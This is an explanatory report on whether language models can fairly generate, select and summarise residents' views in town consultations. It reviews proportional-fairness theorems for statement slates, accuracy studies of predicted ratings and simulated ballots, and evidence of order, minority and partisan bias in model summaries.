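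| 2β + δ | If every member would rate the missing statement 6, the group can complain when they all rate their own statement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or lower |
| 2 | 3 or lower |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | Never |

On a scale from 1 to 6, nobody can be more than five levels short. Once 2β + δ reaches 5, for instance with β = 2 and δ = 1, even the worst possible slate meets the condition, so the theorem is still true but no longer rules out any slate.

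The example also shows how the proof works. Suppose 13 residents would all give a missing ten-word statement a 6. If all 13 are still in the pool when the procedure reaches level 5 and tries statements of up to ten words, one of its queries is for a statement that as many people as possible would rate 6. The missing statement would have at least 13 supporters, so the model must return one with at least 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 supporters, which means at least 11. These people really would rate it 6, so their predicted ratings are at least 5 and the software counts them all. A ten-word statement needs only ten supporters, so the procedure adds a statement to the slate and removes people from the pool. It therefore cannot move to a lower level while all 13 remain in the pool.

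So at least one of the 13 leaves at level 5 or higher. This person's predicted rating for their own statement is at least 5, which means their real rating is at least 4. That is within two levels of 6, so the complaint fails. The prediction error is doubled because it enters both when the software counts supporters and when it matches a person to a statement.

(In this particular case 12 people would be enough, since 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 supporters must in practice mean ten. The general formula does not take advantage of such rounding.)

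### Could a cleverer procedure do better?

Hardly. Boehmer and colleagues prove two limits that apply to every procedure that relies on such queries, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

Theorem 3.3 concerns the rating levels and shows that no procedure can guarantee a value of $b$ below 2β + δ without requiring larger groups. With β = 1, a statement that a resident would rate 1 and another that the same resident would rate 3 can both have a predicted rating of 2. In the case Boehmer and colleagues construct for the proof, everyone's predicted rating is the same for every statement the model returns, so the procedure cannot tell which of these statements a neglected group would like.

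Theorem 3.4 concerns the size of the group. If the slate has $|W|$ statements, no procedure can guarantee a value of $d$ as low as

$$\frac{1}{\mu} \cdot \frac{|W|}{|W|\gamma + 1}$$

even if it predicts every rating exactly and lets $b$ be as large as it likes. With γ = 0.8 and ten statements, the fraction is 10/9, or about 1.11, compared with 1.25 in the guarantee. With 50 statements it is 1.22. There is some room for improvement on short slates, then, and very little on long ones. Boehmer and colleagues can close the gap when all statements have the same length, but their method requires the designer to know γ and μ.

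Given these limits, a council would strengthen the guarantee directly by improving the answers, but it would gain almost nothing from a better rule for combining them.

### What a council still would not know

A council would need values for β, γ, δ and μ to apply the theorem. Boehmer and colleagues report none for GPT-4o, and they state that the model comes without guarantees on its answers. Their theorem guarantees a given level of fairness for the slate only if the errors stay within a given limit, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o's errors do. There is a similar gap in a later theorem by Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026). In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, they prove that a few simulated people can represent a large population, but the accuracy depends on how closely each simulation matches the real person.

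The council could learn something about β by asking some residents for their real ratings. But the theorem depends on the largest error, and tests usually report an average. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predictions were off by a little less than one level on average, on a seven-level scale, so some predictions could still have been off by four or five. A full run of the example with 100 residents could take around 2,000 generative queries and 200,000 predictions. If 99.9% of the predictions were within one level of the truth, about 200 would be off by more than that. A single prediction that is off by five levels raises β to 5 and makes the guarantee vacuous for everybody, including the residents whose ratings the model predicted correctly.

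One bad prediction need not ruin the slate. In simulations with artificial voters, the slates were considerably fairer than the worst case the theorem allows. But a council that relied on this result would be relying on tests rather than on the proof.

The error γ is harder still to measure, because doing so requires knowing how many supporters the best possible statement would have. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this in practice. If someone finds a statement with 50 supporters where the model's had 40, the council learns that γ is at most 0.8. If a hundred people try to beat the model's statement and fail, the council learns nothing certain about γ, because a better statement may still exist.

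PROSE, the software that Boehmer and colleagues tested, also differs from the procedure in the theorem. The theorem requires the procedure to try every length from one word up to the whole budget, which for the Bowling Green consultation means 164 lengths. PROSE tries 12, from four to 80 words. Even their simpler theorem, for a model that predicts ratings perfectly and makes only the error γ, would require 41. A group of 30 people in that consultation had a claim to 120 words, but PROSE never requests a statement that long. It could still give the group two shorter statements, which might serve them just as well, but the theorem does not cover this.

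Boehmer and colleagues chose the shorter list to save money and because a quicker version of the procedure had done almost as well in their simulations. That is sensible for an experiment, but a council that cited the theorem in its consultation report would need to check whether its own software met the theorem's conditions.

### Adding residents' own statements and votes

Adding more candidate statements is an easy way to partly remedy some of these weaknesses. The proof still holds wherever the statements come from, as long as they are short enough. The council could add every statement that residents wrote. If Cal had written "Keep the street open for deliveries", the procedure would have considered it even though the model never produced it, although a wrong prediction could still have kept it off the slate.

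Fish and colleagues propose a stronger safeguard for important decisions, called "trust, but verify". Participants vote on each other's statements as well as on the model's slate. The council adopts the slate only if no participant's statement gives some group a justified complaint. If one does, the council can run the procedure again or use the votes to choose a fair slate from the statements people voted on. Cal and Dee would have stopped the faulty slate this way if one of them had written the missing statement.

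This check works even if all the model's answers are wrong, because it relies on people's real ratings. But it proves less than the original theorem, because it covers only the statements participants wrote, whereas BJR covers every statement anyone could write. The check would therefore miss a compromise that nobody thought of. It also needs many votes. Six residents can easily rate each other's statements, but a thousand residents won't each rate a thousand statements, so the council would again have to fill in missing opinions.

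### A right to veto instead of a share of the slate

A council may want a single statement that everyone can accept, rather than a slate. To find one, Chooi and colleagues propose replacing the Schulze method in the Habermas Machine with a veto rule. Under this rule, a coalition can block a statement if there are enough alternatives that all its members prefer to it. The statements that no coalition can block form the proportional veto core.

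With 16 drafts it is easy to count the alternatives. To extend the idea to everything a model might write, Chooi and colleagues measure alternatives by how likely the model is to produce them in reply to a fixed prompt. If $T$ is the coalition, it can block a statement when its members all prefer a set of alternatives that the model produces with a probability of more than

$$1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon$$

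The small number $\epsilon$ makes blocking slightly harder, so that at least a share $\epsilon$ of what the model writes cannot be blocked by any coalition. Without it, every statement might be blocked, because the model could always generate a slightly better one.

The procedure for finding a safe statement starts with the model writing several statements. The council then picks residents at random, one after another, and each strikes out the remaining statement they like least. The last statement left wins. With four statements, Ana might strike out "Widen the road", Cal "Ban all vehicles" and Dee "Close the street to cars", so "Close the street at weekends only" would win.

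No coalition of these residents can block the winner. To do so, its members would all have to prefer a large enough set of other statements to the winner. Each member struck out a statement while the winner was still available, so each struck out something they liked less than the winner. None of those statements can be in the set that they all prefer. A larger coalition has struck out more statements, so too few remain for a veto.

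The rest of the proof shows that a random sample of residents and statements is good enough to represent all of them. The size of the sample does not depend on the size of the population. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95% certainty, the paper's formula gives about 10,800 statements and nearly as many strikes. Chooi and colleagues also prove that no procedure can manage with substantially fewer in the worst case, and that halving $\epsilon$ roughly quadruples the number.

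The first resident would have to read 10,800 statements to find the worst one, which no real consultation could require. In tests, 20 statements and 20 simulated voters were usually enough, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A council could instead have a model predict which statement each resident would strike out. The model's errors would again be a problem, and this theorem is less help with them because it assumes that every strike is correct. Its $\epsilon$ allows for an unlucky sample but not for a wrong prediction.

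The veto approach has an advantage on the generative side. Its query requests only one more sample of what the model writes, and any sample is a correct answer, so there is no γ to estimate. But what the model tends to write affects who has a veto. Suppose 30% of residents would rather have any statement that allows deliveries than a ban on all vehicles, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.05. They can block the ban if more than 75% of the model's statements allow deliveries. They therefore have a veto if the model writes such statements 80% of the time but not if it writes them 60% of the time, even though their opinions are the same in both cases.

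Chooi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the distribution of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other things, drawing a participant at random and having the model write from that person's point of view. That seems fairer than a single neutral prompt, since each opinion would carry weight according to how many people hold it. The result would still depend on how well the model expresses each opinion.

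### Fairness in the choice of each word

Both approaches let the model do the writing and then apply a fair rule to the results. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this gives the model a new kind of control over the agenda, because nobody can see how it interprets a request for a fair statement or which compromises it makes. They instead apply the fair rule during the writing, one token at a time.

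A separate model stands in for each participant. It can be an ordinary model with the participant's opinion in its prompt, and it gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a finished statement $X$ gives $U_i(X)$, which serves as participant $i$'s rating of the statement. The procedure then looks for a lottery over finished statements, in which statement $X$ has probability $p(X)$, that maximises

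$$\prod_i \sum_X p(X)\, U_i(X)$$

Because the formula multiplies the participants' expected ratings, a lottery scores badly if any participant's expected rating is close to zero. By a known result in social choice theory, the lottery with the highest score is also stable against coalitions. If 30% of the participants could distribute 30% of the probability as they liked, they could not make any of their members better off without making another member worse off. For councils that want a single statement instead of a lottery, Blair and Larson search for the statement whose lowest rating from any participant's stand-in is as high as possible.

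The guarantee for the lottery is exact, but the calculation has to list every possible finished statement. The test of the method used three options at each of four positions, which makes 81 statements. With 40 positions there would be about 12 billion billion. The method also treats the stand-ins fairly, but not necessarily the people they represent. If Dee's stand-in misrepresents her, she gets a fair share of influence for opinions she doesn't hold. Even a good stand-in measures how likely Dee would be to write a sentence, and she may well agree with sentences she would never have written.

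## How accurately do models predict and express people's views?

Applying the theorems to a real slate requires measuring the model's errors. Researchers test predicted ratings by hiding some of people's real ratings from the model and comparing its predictions with the hidden ratings. To test the statements a model writes, some researchers have asked people whether the statements represent them, and others have used a model to judge this.

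### Predicting a hidden rating

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. The participants answered open questions and rated five example statements by how well each captured their view, from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6). GPT-4o then predicted each rating from that person's other answers, including their other four ratings and the reasons for them. Its average error over all 500 ratings was 0.93 levels.

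The slate procedure depends mostly on the order of the ratings, because it has to find the people who like a statement most. Fish and colleagues took pairs of actual ratings that differed, such as a 5 from one person and a 2 from another, and found that the model predicted the right order in 86.7% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. Most mistakes involved ratings only one level apart. When both ratings were of the same statement, the order was still right 83.3% of the time, so the model must have made some use of what each person wrote, rather than only recognising which statements are popular.

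These were favourable conditions. Participants spent about 26 minutes writing answers of up to 868 words, not counting the reasons for their ratings. A council usually has a few lines from each resident and no ratings.

### What does 93 out of 100 mean?

A good test of a finished slate is to show it to people. Fish and colleagues first did this in a November 2023 pilot on how far chatbots should adapt their answers to individual users. They surveyed 100 US residents, and GPT-4 predicted 600 hidden ratings, typically to within one level on a five-level scale. The procedure then produced five statements, which the researchers showed to 100 other US residents. They matched 20 of these people to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible. Of the 100, 75 said their statement captured their full opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

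Four of the five statements were about privacy and users' control over their data, and the fifth was about false information. The repetition surprised Fish and colleagues, so they read the original answers and found that 72 of the first 100 participants had raised privacy or user control without being prompted. The model had therefore not made the theme up, and four statements out of five is a reasonable share.

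But the repetition makes the 93 hard to interpret. If most people agree on a topic, almost any sensible slate will please them, and this pilot had no second slate for comparison. The closest comparison is an example statement from the first survey, that users should always be able to opt out of personalisation. GPT-4 had written it without seeing anyone's answers, and 49 of 100 people said it captured their opinion "perfectly". Fish and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the 75, since the first group had spent much longer thinking about the topic. The second group also had five statements to choose from instead of one. Even so, the result suggests that a statement can match many people's views without being based on their answers.

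Fish and colleagues also point out that each group of 20 clearly preferred its own statement to the other four, which they see as evidence that the statements capture real differences. However, they had formed the groups from those same ratings. Matching people to their favourite statements would have produced a similar pattern even if the five statements were nearly identical and people had rated them a little inconsistently.

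The abortion pilot, which replaced the chatbot one in the latest version of the paper, fixes the main problem. It uses a topic on which people disagree, and it has a comparison slate, which GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the participants' answers. A new sample of 100 people rated both slates:

| | Slate from the procedure | Slate from one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Captured "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
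| Captured "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| Captured less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group that would rather have a statement from the other slate, by the BJR test | 5 | 9 |

The procedure's slate scored slightly better on every measure. With 100 people, the difference between 84 and 78 in the top two categories could well be due to chance. The test found no violation of BJR in either slate, because a group needed at least 20 members to have a justified complaint. Most of the satisfaction seems to come from the model's ability to write statements people like, which a single prompt also uses. The procedure's main advantage is that an outsider can see how it allotted the statements.

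The two slates also differ in variety, which the ratings don't capture. Three of the procedure's five statements are very similar defences of legal abortion, in line with the roughly 60% of participants who held that view. The single prompt produced more varied positions, including legality up to a certain point in pregnancy. About eight of the first 100 participants had liked a statement of that kind best among the examples, too few to justify giving it one of the five places. A politician would learn about more positions from the single prompt's slate, but the procedure's slate would give a better idea of their relative support.

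In both pilots, the final judges had contributed nothing to the slate. Their ratings are good evidence that the slate suits the wider public, but the people whose answers went into it never said whether it represented them. Human judges also need checking. In the abortion pilot, the researchers removed four or five recruits from each group of 110 because they appeared to have used a language model to answer. One had pasted in the words "You've hit the Free plan limit for GPT-4o".

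### When a model judges the slate

The tests of PROSE, the slate software from 2025, had no human judges. Boehmer and colleagues used four datasets, and three of them consist of reviews that patients had posted online, two sets about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug, with 80 reviewers in each. Only the fourth, the Bowling Green comments, concerns a political question. They compared PROSE with four other methods:

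- GPT-4o writes a slate from one prompt that gives only the topic.
- GPT-4o writes a slate from one prompt that includes everyone's comments.
- An algorithm sorts people into clusters by the similarity of their comments, and GPT-4o writes one statement for each cluster.
- PROSE itself runs with room for five statements of any length instead of a word budget.

To look for unfairness, they drew 100 statements from those that PROSE had generated along the way, and checked for each whether some group had a justified complaint about not getting it. The percentages are the shares of statements for which a group did:

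| Method | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 19% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| Five statements of any length | 31% | 34% | 20% | 22% |
| One statement per cluster | 30% | 23% | 17% | 37% |
| One prompt with all comments | 65% | 36% | 39% | 13% |
| One prompt with only the topic | 68% | 41% | 19% | 32% |

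PROSE had the fewest violations everywhere. It also had the highest average score for how well people's own statements captured their views, and 14 of the 16 differences in average score were statistically significant at the 5% level. But BJR allows no violations, so even with a violation rate of only 5% in Bowling Green, the slate did not meet the condition under the matching PROSE gave it.

The comparison is biased in both directions. It favors PROSE because the 100 statements came from PROSE's own run, which gave PROSE, but not the other methods, a chance to include each of them in its slate. It favors the single-prompt slates because Boehmer and colleagues matched people to them using the same scores they used to evaluate the slates, but kept PROSE's original matching. They estimate that rematching would typically raise PROSE's average score by about 15%.

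A bigger problem is that the scores used as the reviewers' "true" preferences came from GPT-4o, because asking the reviewers themselves was not feasible. PROSE also uses GPT-4o to predict ratings, with a prompt that requests only a number. The evaluation used a longer prompt, which had the model summarise the person's opinion, list what the statement missed or contradicted, and then give a score from 1 to 6. The violations in the table are therefore cases in which GPT-4o's scores under the longer prompt conflicted with a slate chosen partly from its ratings under the shorter one.

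Boehmer and colleagues checked both prompts against real votes. Of the 2,031 people in the full Bowling Green data, 51 had voted for at least five of other people's comments and against at least five. The researchers sampled five supported and five opposed comments for each of the 51. Both prompts gave the supported comments a higher average score than the opposed ones for 43 of these people (84%).

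That is clearly better than chance, but the test is easier than it looks. It averages over ten votes, so it shows little about any single prediction. And because people tend to vote for popular comments, a prompt that ignored the person and scored comments by their general appeal might have done quite well. Fish and colleagues had ruled out that explanation for their predictions, but Boehmer and colleagues report no such check.

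They then compared the two prompts. For each person, they calculated the gap between the average scores of supported and opposed comments. Across the 51 people, the gaps from the two prompts had a correlation of only 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Boehmer and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the evaluation is fairly independent of PROSE. But it also means that the strength of a person's preferences under one prompt barely predicts their strength under the other, and the slate procedure uses the strength of people's ratings to decide who gets which statement.

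The prompts are also less independent than the correlation makes them look. Each was wrong about eight people, and four people were in both groups. If the errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about one person. The evaluation cannot detect errors that both prompts share. If GPT-4o underestimates how much short, badly spelled comments about wheelchair access mean to the people who wrote them, it may do so under both prompts, and the slate will then look fair.

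The tests of generative queries have the same weakness. Fish and colleagues drew 1,000 random groups of four from their participants and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group. They compared it with the four statements the members had written themselves, scoring each statement by the lowest rating anyone in the group would give it. GPT-4o's statement beat all four in 61% of groups, and the best of four attempts did so in 79%. A single attempt would have won in 20% of groups if GPT-4o's statements had been no better than the members' own. The margin is large, but GPT-4o predicted all the ratings, and nobody in the groups saw its statements.

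While building this query, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for people who broadly agreed, but poor at finding such people in a larger group. They used a clustering algorithm to find them instead, as did Boehmer and colleagues, who ran into the same problem.

### How much error can a slate absorb?

Real preferences are hard to observe, so Boehmer and colleagues also built an artificial world in which they could compute every rating. It had 60 voters, each with a position from 1 to 5 on five issues. A statement took positions on some of the issues, and a voter's rating depended on how close those positions were to their own. The researchers could then add errors of a known size, run the version of the procedure that the main theorem covers, and count how many of 100 such worlds ended with a violation of exact BJR:

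| Largest error in a predicted rating | Smallest share of possible supporters found | Worlds with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 of 100 |
| 1 | 85% | 45 of 100 |
| 2 | 70% | 100 of 100 |
| 3 | 55% | 100 of 100 |

The other two kinds of error, in the level of agreement and the length of statements, grew along with these. When the researchers made every error as harmful as its limit allowed, the figure rose from 45 to 68.

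With perfect answers, the procedure works as the theorem promises, but small errors are enough to break the guarantee. Ratings in this world could range from −7.5 to 12.5, so an error of one point is only a twentieth of the scale. GPT-4o's average error on abortion was 0.93 on a scale six levels wide, which is proportionally about three times as large, and individual errors can be larger still. On this evidence, a real slate will probably violate exact BJR somewhere, as the PROSE slates did. The count includes small violations, and a council may accept a slate that leaves one group slightly short of its due, but it should not describe that slate as satisfying BJR.

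### Right about the town, wrong about its residents

A model can predict the overall result of a vote almost perfectly without any information about individual voters. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents vote to close the high street. A model that predicts yes for 600 residents chosen at random and no for the rest gets the total exactly right, but on average only 52% of its individual predictions are correct ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$).

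Suppose another model is right about 80% of residents, but all 200 of its errors are opponents it mistakes for supporters. It predicts 800 votes in favour, 20 percentage points too many. If it were wrong about 20% of each side instead, it would predict 560. Whether errors cancel out therefore depends on whose views the model gets wrong, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a thesis on digital twins, uses data from Brazucracia, a website where volunteers compared policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and 267 people made 8,719 choices between pairs of them. The thesis fine-tuned several small models on the choices of half the participants, then tested them on the choices of the other half.

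The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and the others mostly got about 70%. The thesis compares them with a party-line rule, which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons, which covered six models and four combinations of the voter's side and the policy's side. When people on the left chose between one of Lula's policies and one that was not his, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of choices correctly when both policies came from the same candidate, where the party-line rule makes no prediction.

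These predictions fall well short of representing a particular person, so "twin" is a generous name for them. For the people in the test, the models had only a profile of age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and none of the person's own choices. Two left-wing men of 26 with master's degrees from Rio would get the same twin, even if they disagreed about privatisation. The result does show that profiles contain more political information than party loyalty alone, which is useful for estimating what a population thinks.

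All six models predicted the choices of liberals better than those of conservatives and centrists, and those of graduates better than those of non-graduates, even when their training data included equal numbers of people from each group. A council that used such twins would misjudge some groups of residents more often than others, as in the second example above.

For the population, the thesis measures how popular each policy is by the share of its comparisons that it wins. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people chose policy $i$ over policy $j$, then the win rate of policy $i$ is

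$$W_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}$$

Win rates from a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, explained only about 30% of the variation in the win rates from all 267. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only seven to ten percentage points. Predictions therefore help most when there are very few real answers, which is also when a council has the fewest answers to check them against. The 267 participants were volunteers on a website, so the result does not extend to Brazil as a whole.

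### Simulated ballots for people who stay at home

In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used survey and voting data from three US presidential elections and from Aarau, a Swiss town where residents had voted in 2023 on which local projects to fund. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 filled in a whole ballot for each real voter, based on a description that included the person's political views and the kinds of project they liked. The researchers compared the simulated and real choices pair by pair.

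In the US elections, which had two options, the models' ballots matched people's 82% of the time. In the actual Aarau vote, which had many projects to choose from, agreement on individual ballots was only about 5%. When the voting format changed, for instance from approving projects to dividing points among them, people's choices stayed 97% consistent, compared with 72% for GPT-3.5's.

The collective results were much closer. Aarau chose its winners by the method of equal shares, which gives each voter control over an equal part of the budget. Under this method and a similar one, the average agreement between the winners from simulated ballots and the real winners was 69%. Agreement was considerably lower under the more common method of funding the most popular projects until the money runs out. Equal shares funds more projects, which makes some overlap more likely, but most of its advantage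 remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

Majumdar and colleagues then asked whether simulated ballots could make up for low turnout. They removed the ballots of 126 out of 252 voters and replaced 94 of them with simulated ones. This brought the outcome closer to the full vote, and it worked better when the missing voters had little interest in politics than when they were chosen at random. Removing a random half of the voters mostly adds noise, whereas removing the less engaged half reduces support for particular projects, and simulated ballots can partly restore that support. The journal version, *Generative AI voting* (2026), covers 363 elections instead of 306 and reaches the same conclusion.

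This result concerns outcomes, and it gives little reason to let a model vote on an individual's behalf. A ballot that a model filled in for an Aarau resident who stayed at home would have looked very little like the one the resident would have cast. The "abstainers" were also people who had voted, since the researchers needed real ballots for comparison. People who never vote may differ from them in ways that no survey of voters would detect. A language model may also not be the right tool, since an ordinary machine-learning model did slightly better than all three language models on both individual ballots and collective results.

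### The age of the models

All these figures come from models available between 2020 and 2024. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a late-2026 model would work for a council. A stronger model may well write better statements and find like-minded people without a clustering algorithm. Other errors arise because information is missing from the data. If Dee's only comment is "Keep the street open for deliveries", no model can infer from it what she thinks about benches or whether she would accept a weekend closure.

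A council can measure some of this accuracy itself at little cost. If 50 residents each rate five statements, it can hide each rating in turn, have the model predict it, and compare the two. This gives 250 comparisons for the model, prompts and topic the council plans to use. The council can also show residents the finished slate next to one written from a single prompt, without revealing which is which.

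## How do models distort the opinions they summarise?

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that a model summarising public comments selects some views and groups similar ones, and that at the limit summarising is a decision procedure that turns many inputs into one output. If councillors read one page instead of a thousand comments, a point missing from the page will probably not affect their decision. As Lazar and Manuali acknowledge, officials who summarise by hand plausibly omit and distort views too, because people cannot reliably process that much text. A model can therefore make mistakes and still be an improvement, but a lot depends on whether its mistakes repeatedly affect the same people.

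### Invented content

A model writes by choosing likely pieces of text, and a likely sentence can be false. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

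A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. If it answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and the other ten wrongly, its rate is 100%. A model that answers only 20 correctly and gives wrong answers to 16 of the other 80 has a rate of 20%, even though it has given more wrong answers.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a model summarises, because the test gives it no document and measures only what it remembers from training and whether it admits to gaps. When a model summarises a consultation, all the information is in the prompt. Whether it would guess the date of a treaty or admit to not knowing it is a poor guide to whether it will report comment 417 correctly or write that residents "strongly oppose" something they mildly dislike. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work that is closer to the council's problem. It checks each piece of work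 against the source documents and gives no credit to any that contains a serious invention. However, it does not test whether a summary fairly represents the views of a thousand people.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates, containing 1,242 speeches from 2005 and 2006. The usual automatic measures of summary quality were poor at catching false attributions. In an invented debate about office spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped the supporter's and opponent's positions scored 0.72 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, while a correct paraphrase scored only 0.62.

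They therefore scored each speaker separately. Another model extracted everything that the summary attributed to a speaker, and the researchers compared this with the original speech. One score measures how much of the attributed content the speech supports, so inventions lower it, and the other measures how much of the speech the summary includes, so omissions lower it. Three experts checked the extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate. The differences the study found between political parties were mainly in how much the summaries omitted, and a councillor who only checks whether the statements in a summary are true would miss these omissions.

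### The order of the comments

Models don't use all parts of a long prompt equally. In the parliamentary debates, the two Claude models represented early speakers more accurately than later ones. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured speakers at the end and left out many in the middle entirely. GPT-5 showed the weakest effect. If the council pastes residents' comments into the prompt in date order, those who wrote in the middle of the consultation period could lose influence just because of when they wrote.

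*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested this with much shorter inputs. Ma put together 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise each set in all six possible orders. The prompt requested a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides. On average, the summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first. Position explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity, and measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant effect. Even this small effect is more than one might have expected with only three articles to read.

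However, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a study of 18 models summarising public opinions, reports no meaningful effect of order in its results section, even though its introduction lists order bias among its findings. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that order matters, which fits the introduction but not the results. Short comments may simply be less vulnerable to order bias than long speeches. A council can test for order bias on its own data by shuffling the comments and running the summary again.

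Cunningham and colleagues instructed five models to give equal attention to all speakers, but this had no significant effect on the order bias in any of them. GPT-5's summaries even scored lower with the instruction than without it. Boehmer and colleagues found that two wordings of the same query could produce very different ratings. The wording of a prompt can therefore change the output a great deal without having the effect the designer wants.

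Splitting the task into steps worked better. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument and proposal), then summarised all the issues, all the positions and so on, and finally combined these summaries into one text. This reduced the order bias in every model. In the Claude models, the earliest speakers lost some of their advantage and those in the middle gained.

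### Who chooses the method?

A council has to make many choices before the model processes any text, including whether to use a single prompt or several steps. Turobov and Coyle (2026), whose research Leam (2026) presents in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, analysed the same 63 United Nations documents on artificial intelligence in four ways. They looked for codes, which are labels for meaningful passages, and for themes that group the codes.

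| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts reading by hand | The deepest analysis, including assumptions that the texts leave unstated |
| A statistical model that finds words occurring together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations to support them |
| A customised ChatGPT that followed a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes |
| A script that sent each document to GPT separately | 473 codes with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later reduced to nine |

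All four methods covered the same core areas, such as human rights and security, so a minister who wanted only the main topics could have used any of them. They differed in depth, cost and how much control people had over the interpretation. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among them. The customised ChatGPT struck the best balance between depth and scope, but it sometimes produced spurious output and did not always follow its instructions.

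The script still depended on human choices, although it seemed the most automatic method. Because it processed each document separately, it could not detect that two themes were nearly the same. The researchers had to write the criteria for merging 57 themes into nine, and in their view whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist. The town council would face the same choice if it processed each comment separately to avoid order effects. Depending on the criteria, "access for disabled drivers" might remain a theme or be merged into "parking". Turobov and Coyle used a 2024 model, and a newer one would probably follow instructions better, but that would not settle which criteria are right.

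### Minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* provides the most detailed evidence on minorities. It collected written opinions from 300 US residents on each of ten questions and had 4,500 other people rate summaries of them. It then trained a small model on these ratings to score, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion. The model's scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, but the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.20.

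The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two topics, tariffs and the effect of AI on people's lives, and asked participants whether their view differed from that of most people in the country. Every model represented those who said yes less well than the others. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality.

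The researchers also defined minorities as the 10% of opinions that software identified as least like the others in their group. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers chose the same number of opinions at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so the minority's size does not explain the result.

Few people both felt they were in the minority and held unusual opinions, and the study suggests a different reason why summaries underrepresent each group. People who feel they are in the minority often write hesitantly, which makes their points easier to overlook. Models give less weight to unusual opinions because they concentrate on the dominant patterns in their input. The quality of the summaries rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off.

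Some of this loss is harmless. One of the unusual opinions came from a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary of a thousand opinions can reasonably leave that out. A comment about wheelchair access may be just as rare because few residents use wheelchairs, but leaving it out is harder to justify. Both omissions count the same in the scores. The scoring model may also be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary, and comparing random groups does not rule this out. The gaps are good evidence that minorities fare worse, but weaker evidence of how much of the difference is unfair.

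### Bland consensus

A summary can also include everyone but convey almost no information. "Residents want a high street that works for everybody" would offend neither Ana, who wants to ban cars, nor Dee, who wants deliveries. Asking a model for common ground encourages such sentences, because people find less to object to in a vague statement. The research priorities in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* include techniques for representing diverse views without collapsing them into false consensus.

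Most evidence that models tend to produce similar outputs comes from tasks other than summarising opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Wenger and Kenett (2025) in which different models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than different people's answers were. It also cites Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that the code a model writes varies less than the code it was trained on. The loss of variety was worse in models further trained on human feedback, and raising the temperature or changing the prompt did not fix it.

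This evidence is indirect because it comes from creative writing and code, not public opinions. In the study of 18 models, summaries scored higher on topics where opinions were concentrated, such as tipping, than on topics where they were dispersed, such as online influencers. That fits the worry about blandness, but a short text may also not have room for so many views.

### Political slant and language

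Cunningham and colleagues compared how well the summaries represented members of different parties, after adjusting for speaking order. The Claude models included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said. Phi-4 showed a similar slant when it summarised each speech separately first, but with a single prompt it ignored so many speakers that the researchers could not measure any difference between parties. A council that fixes one distortion should therefore test again for others.

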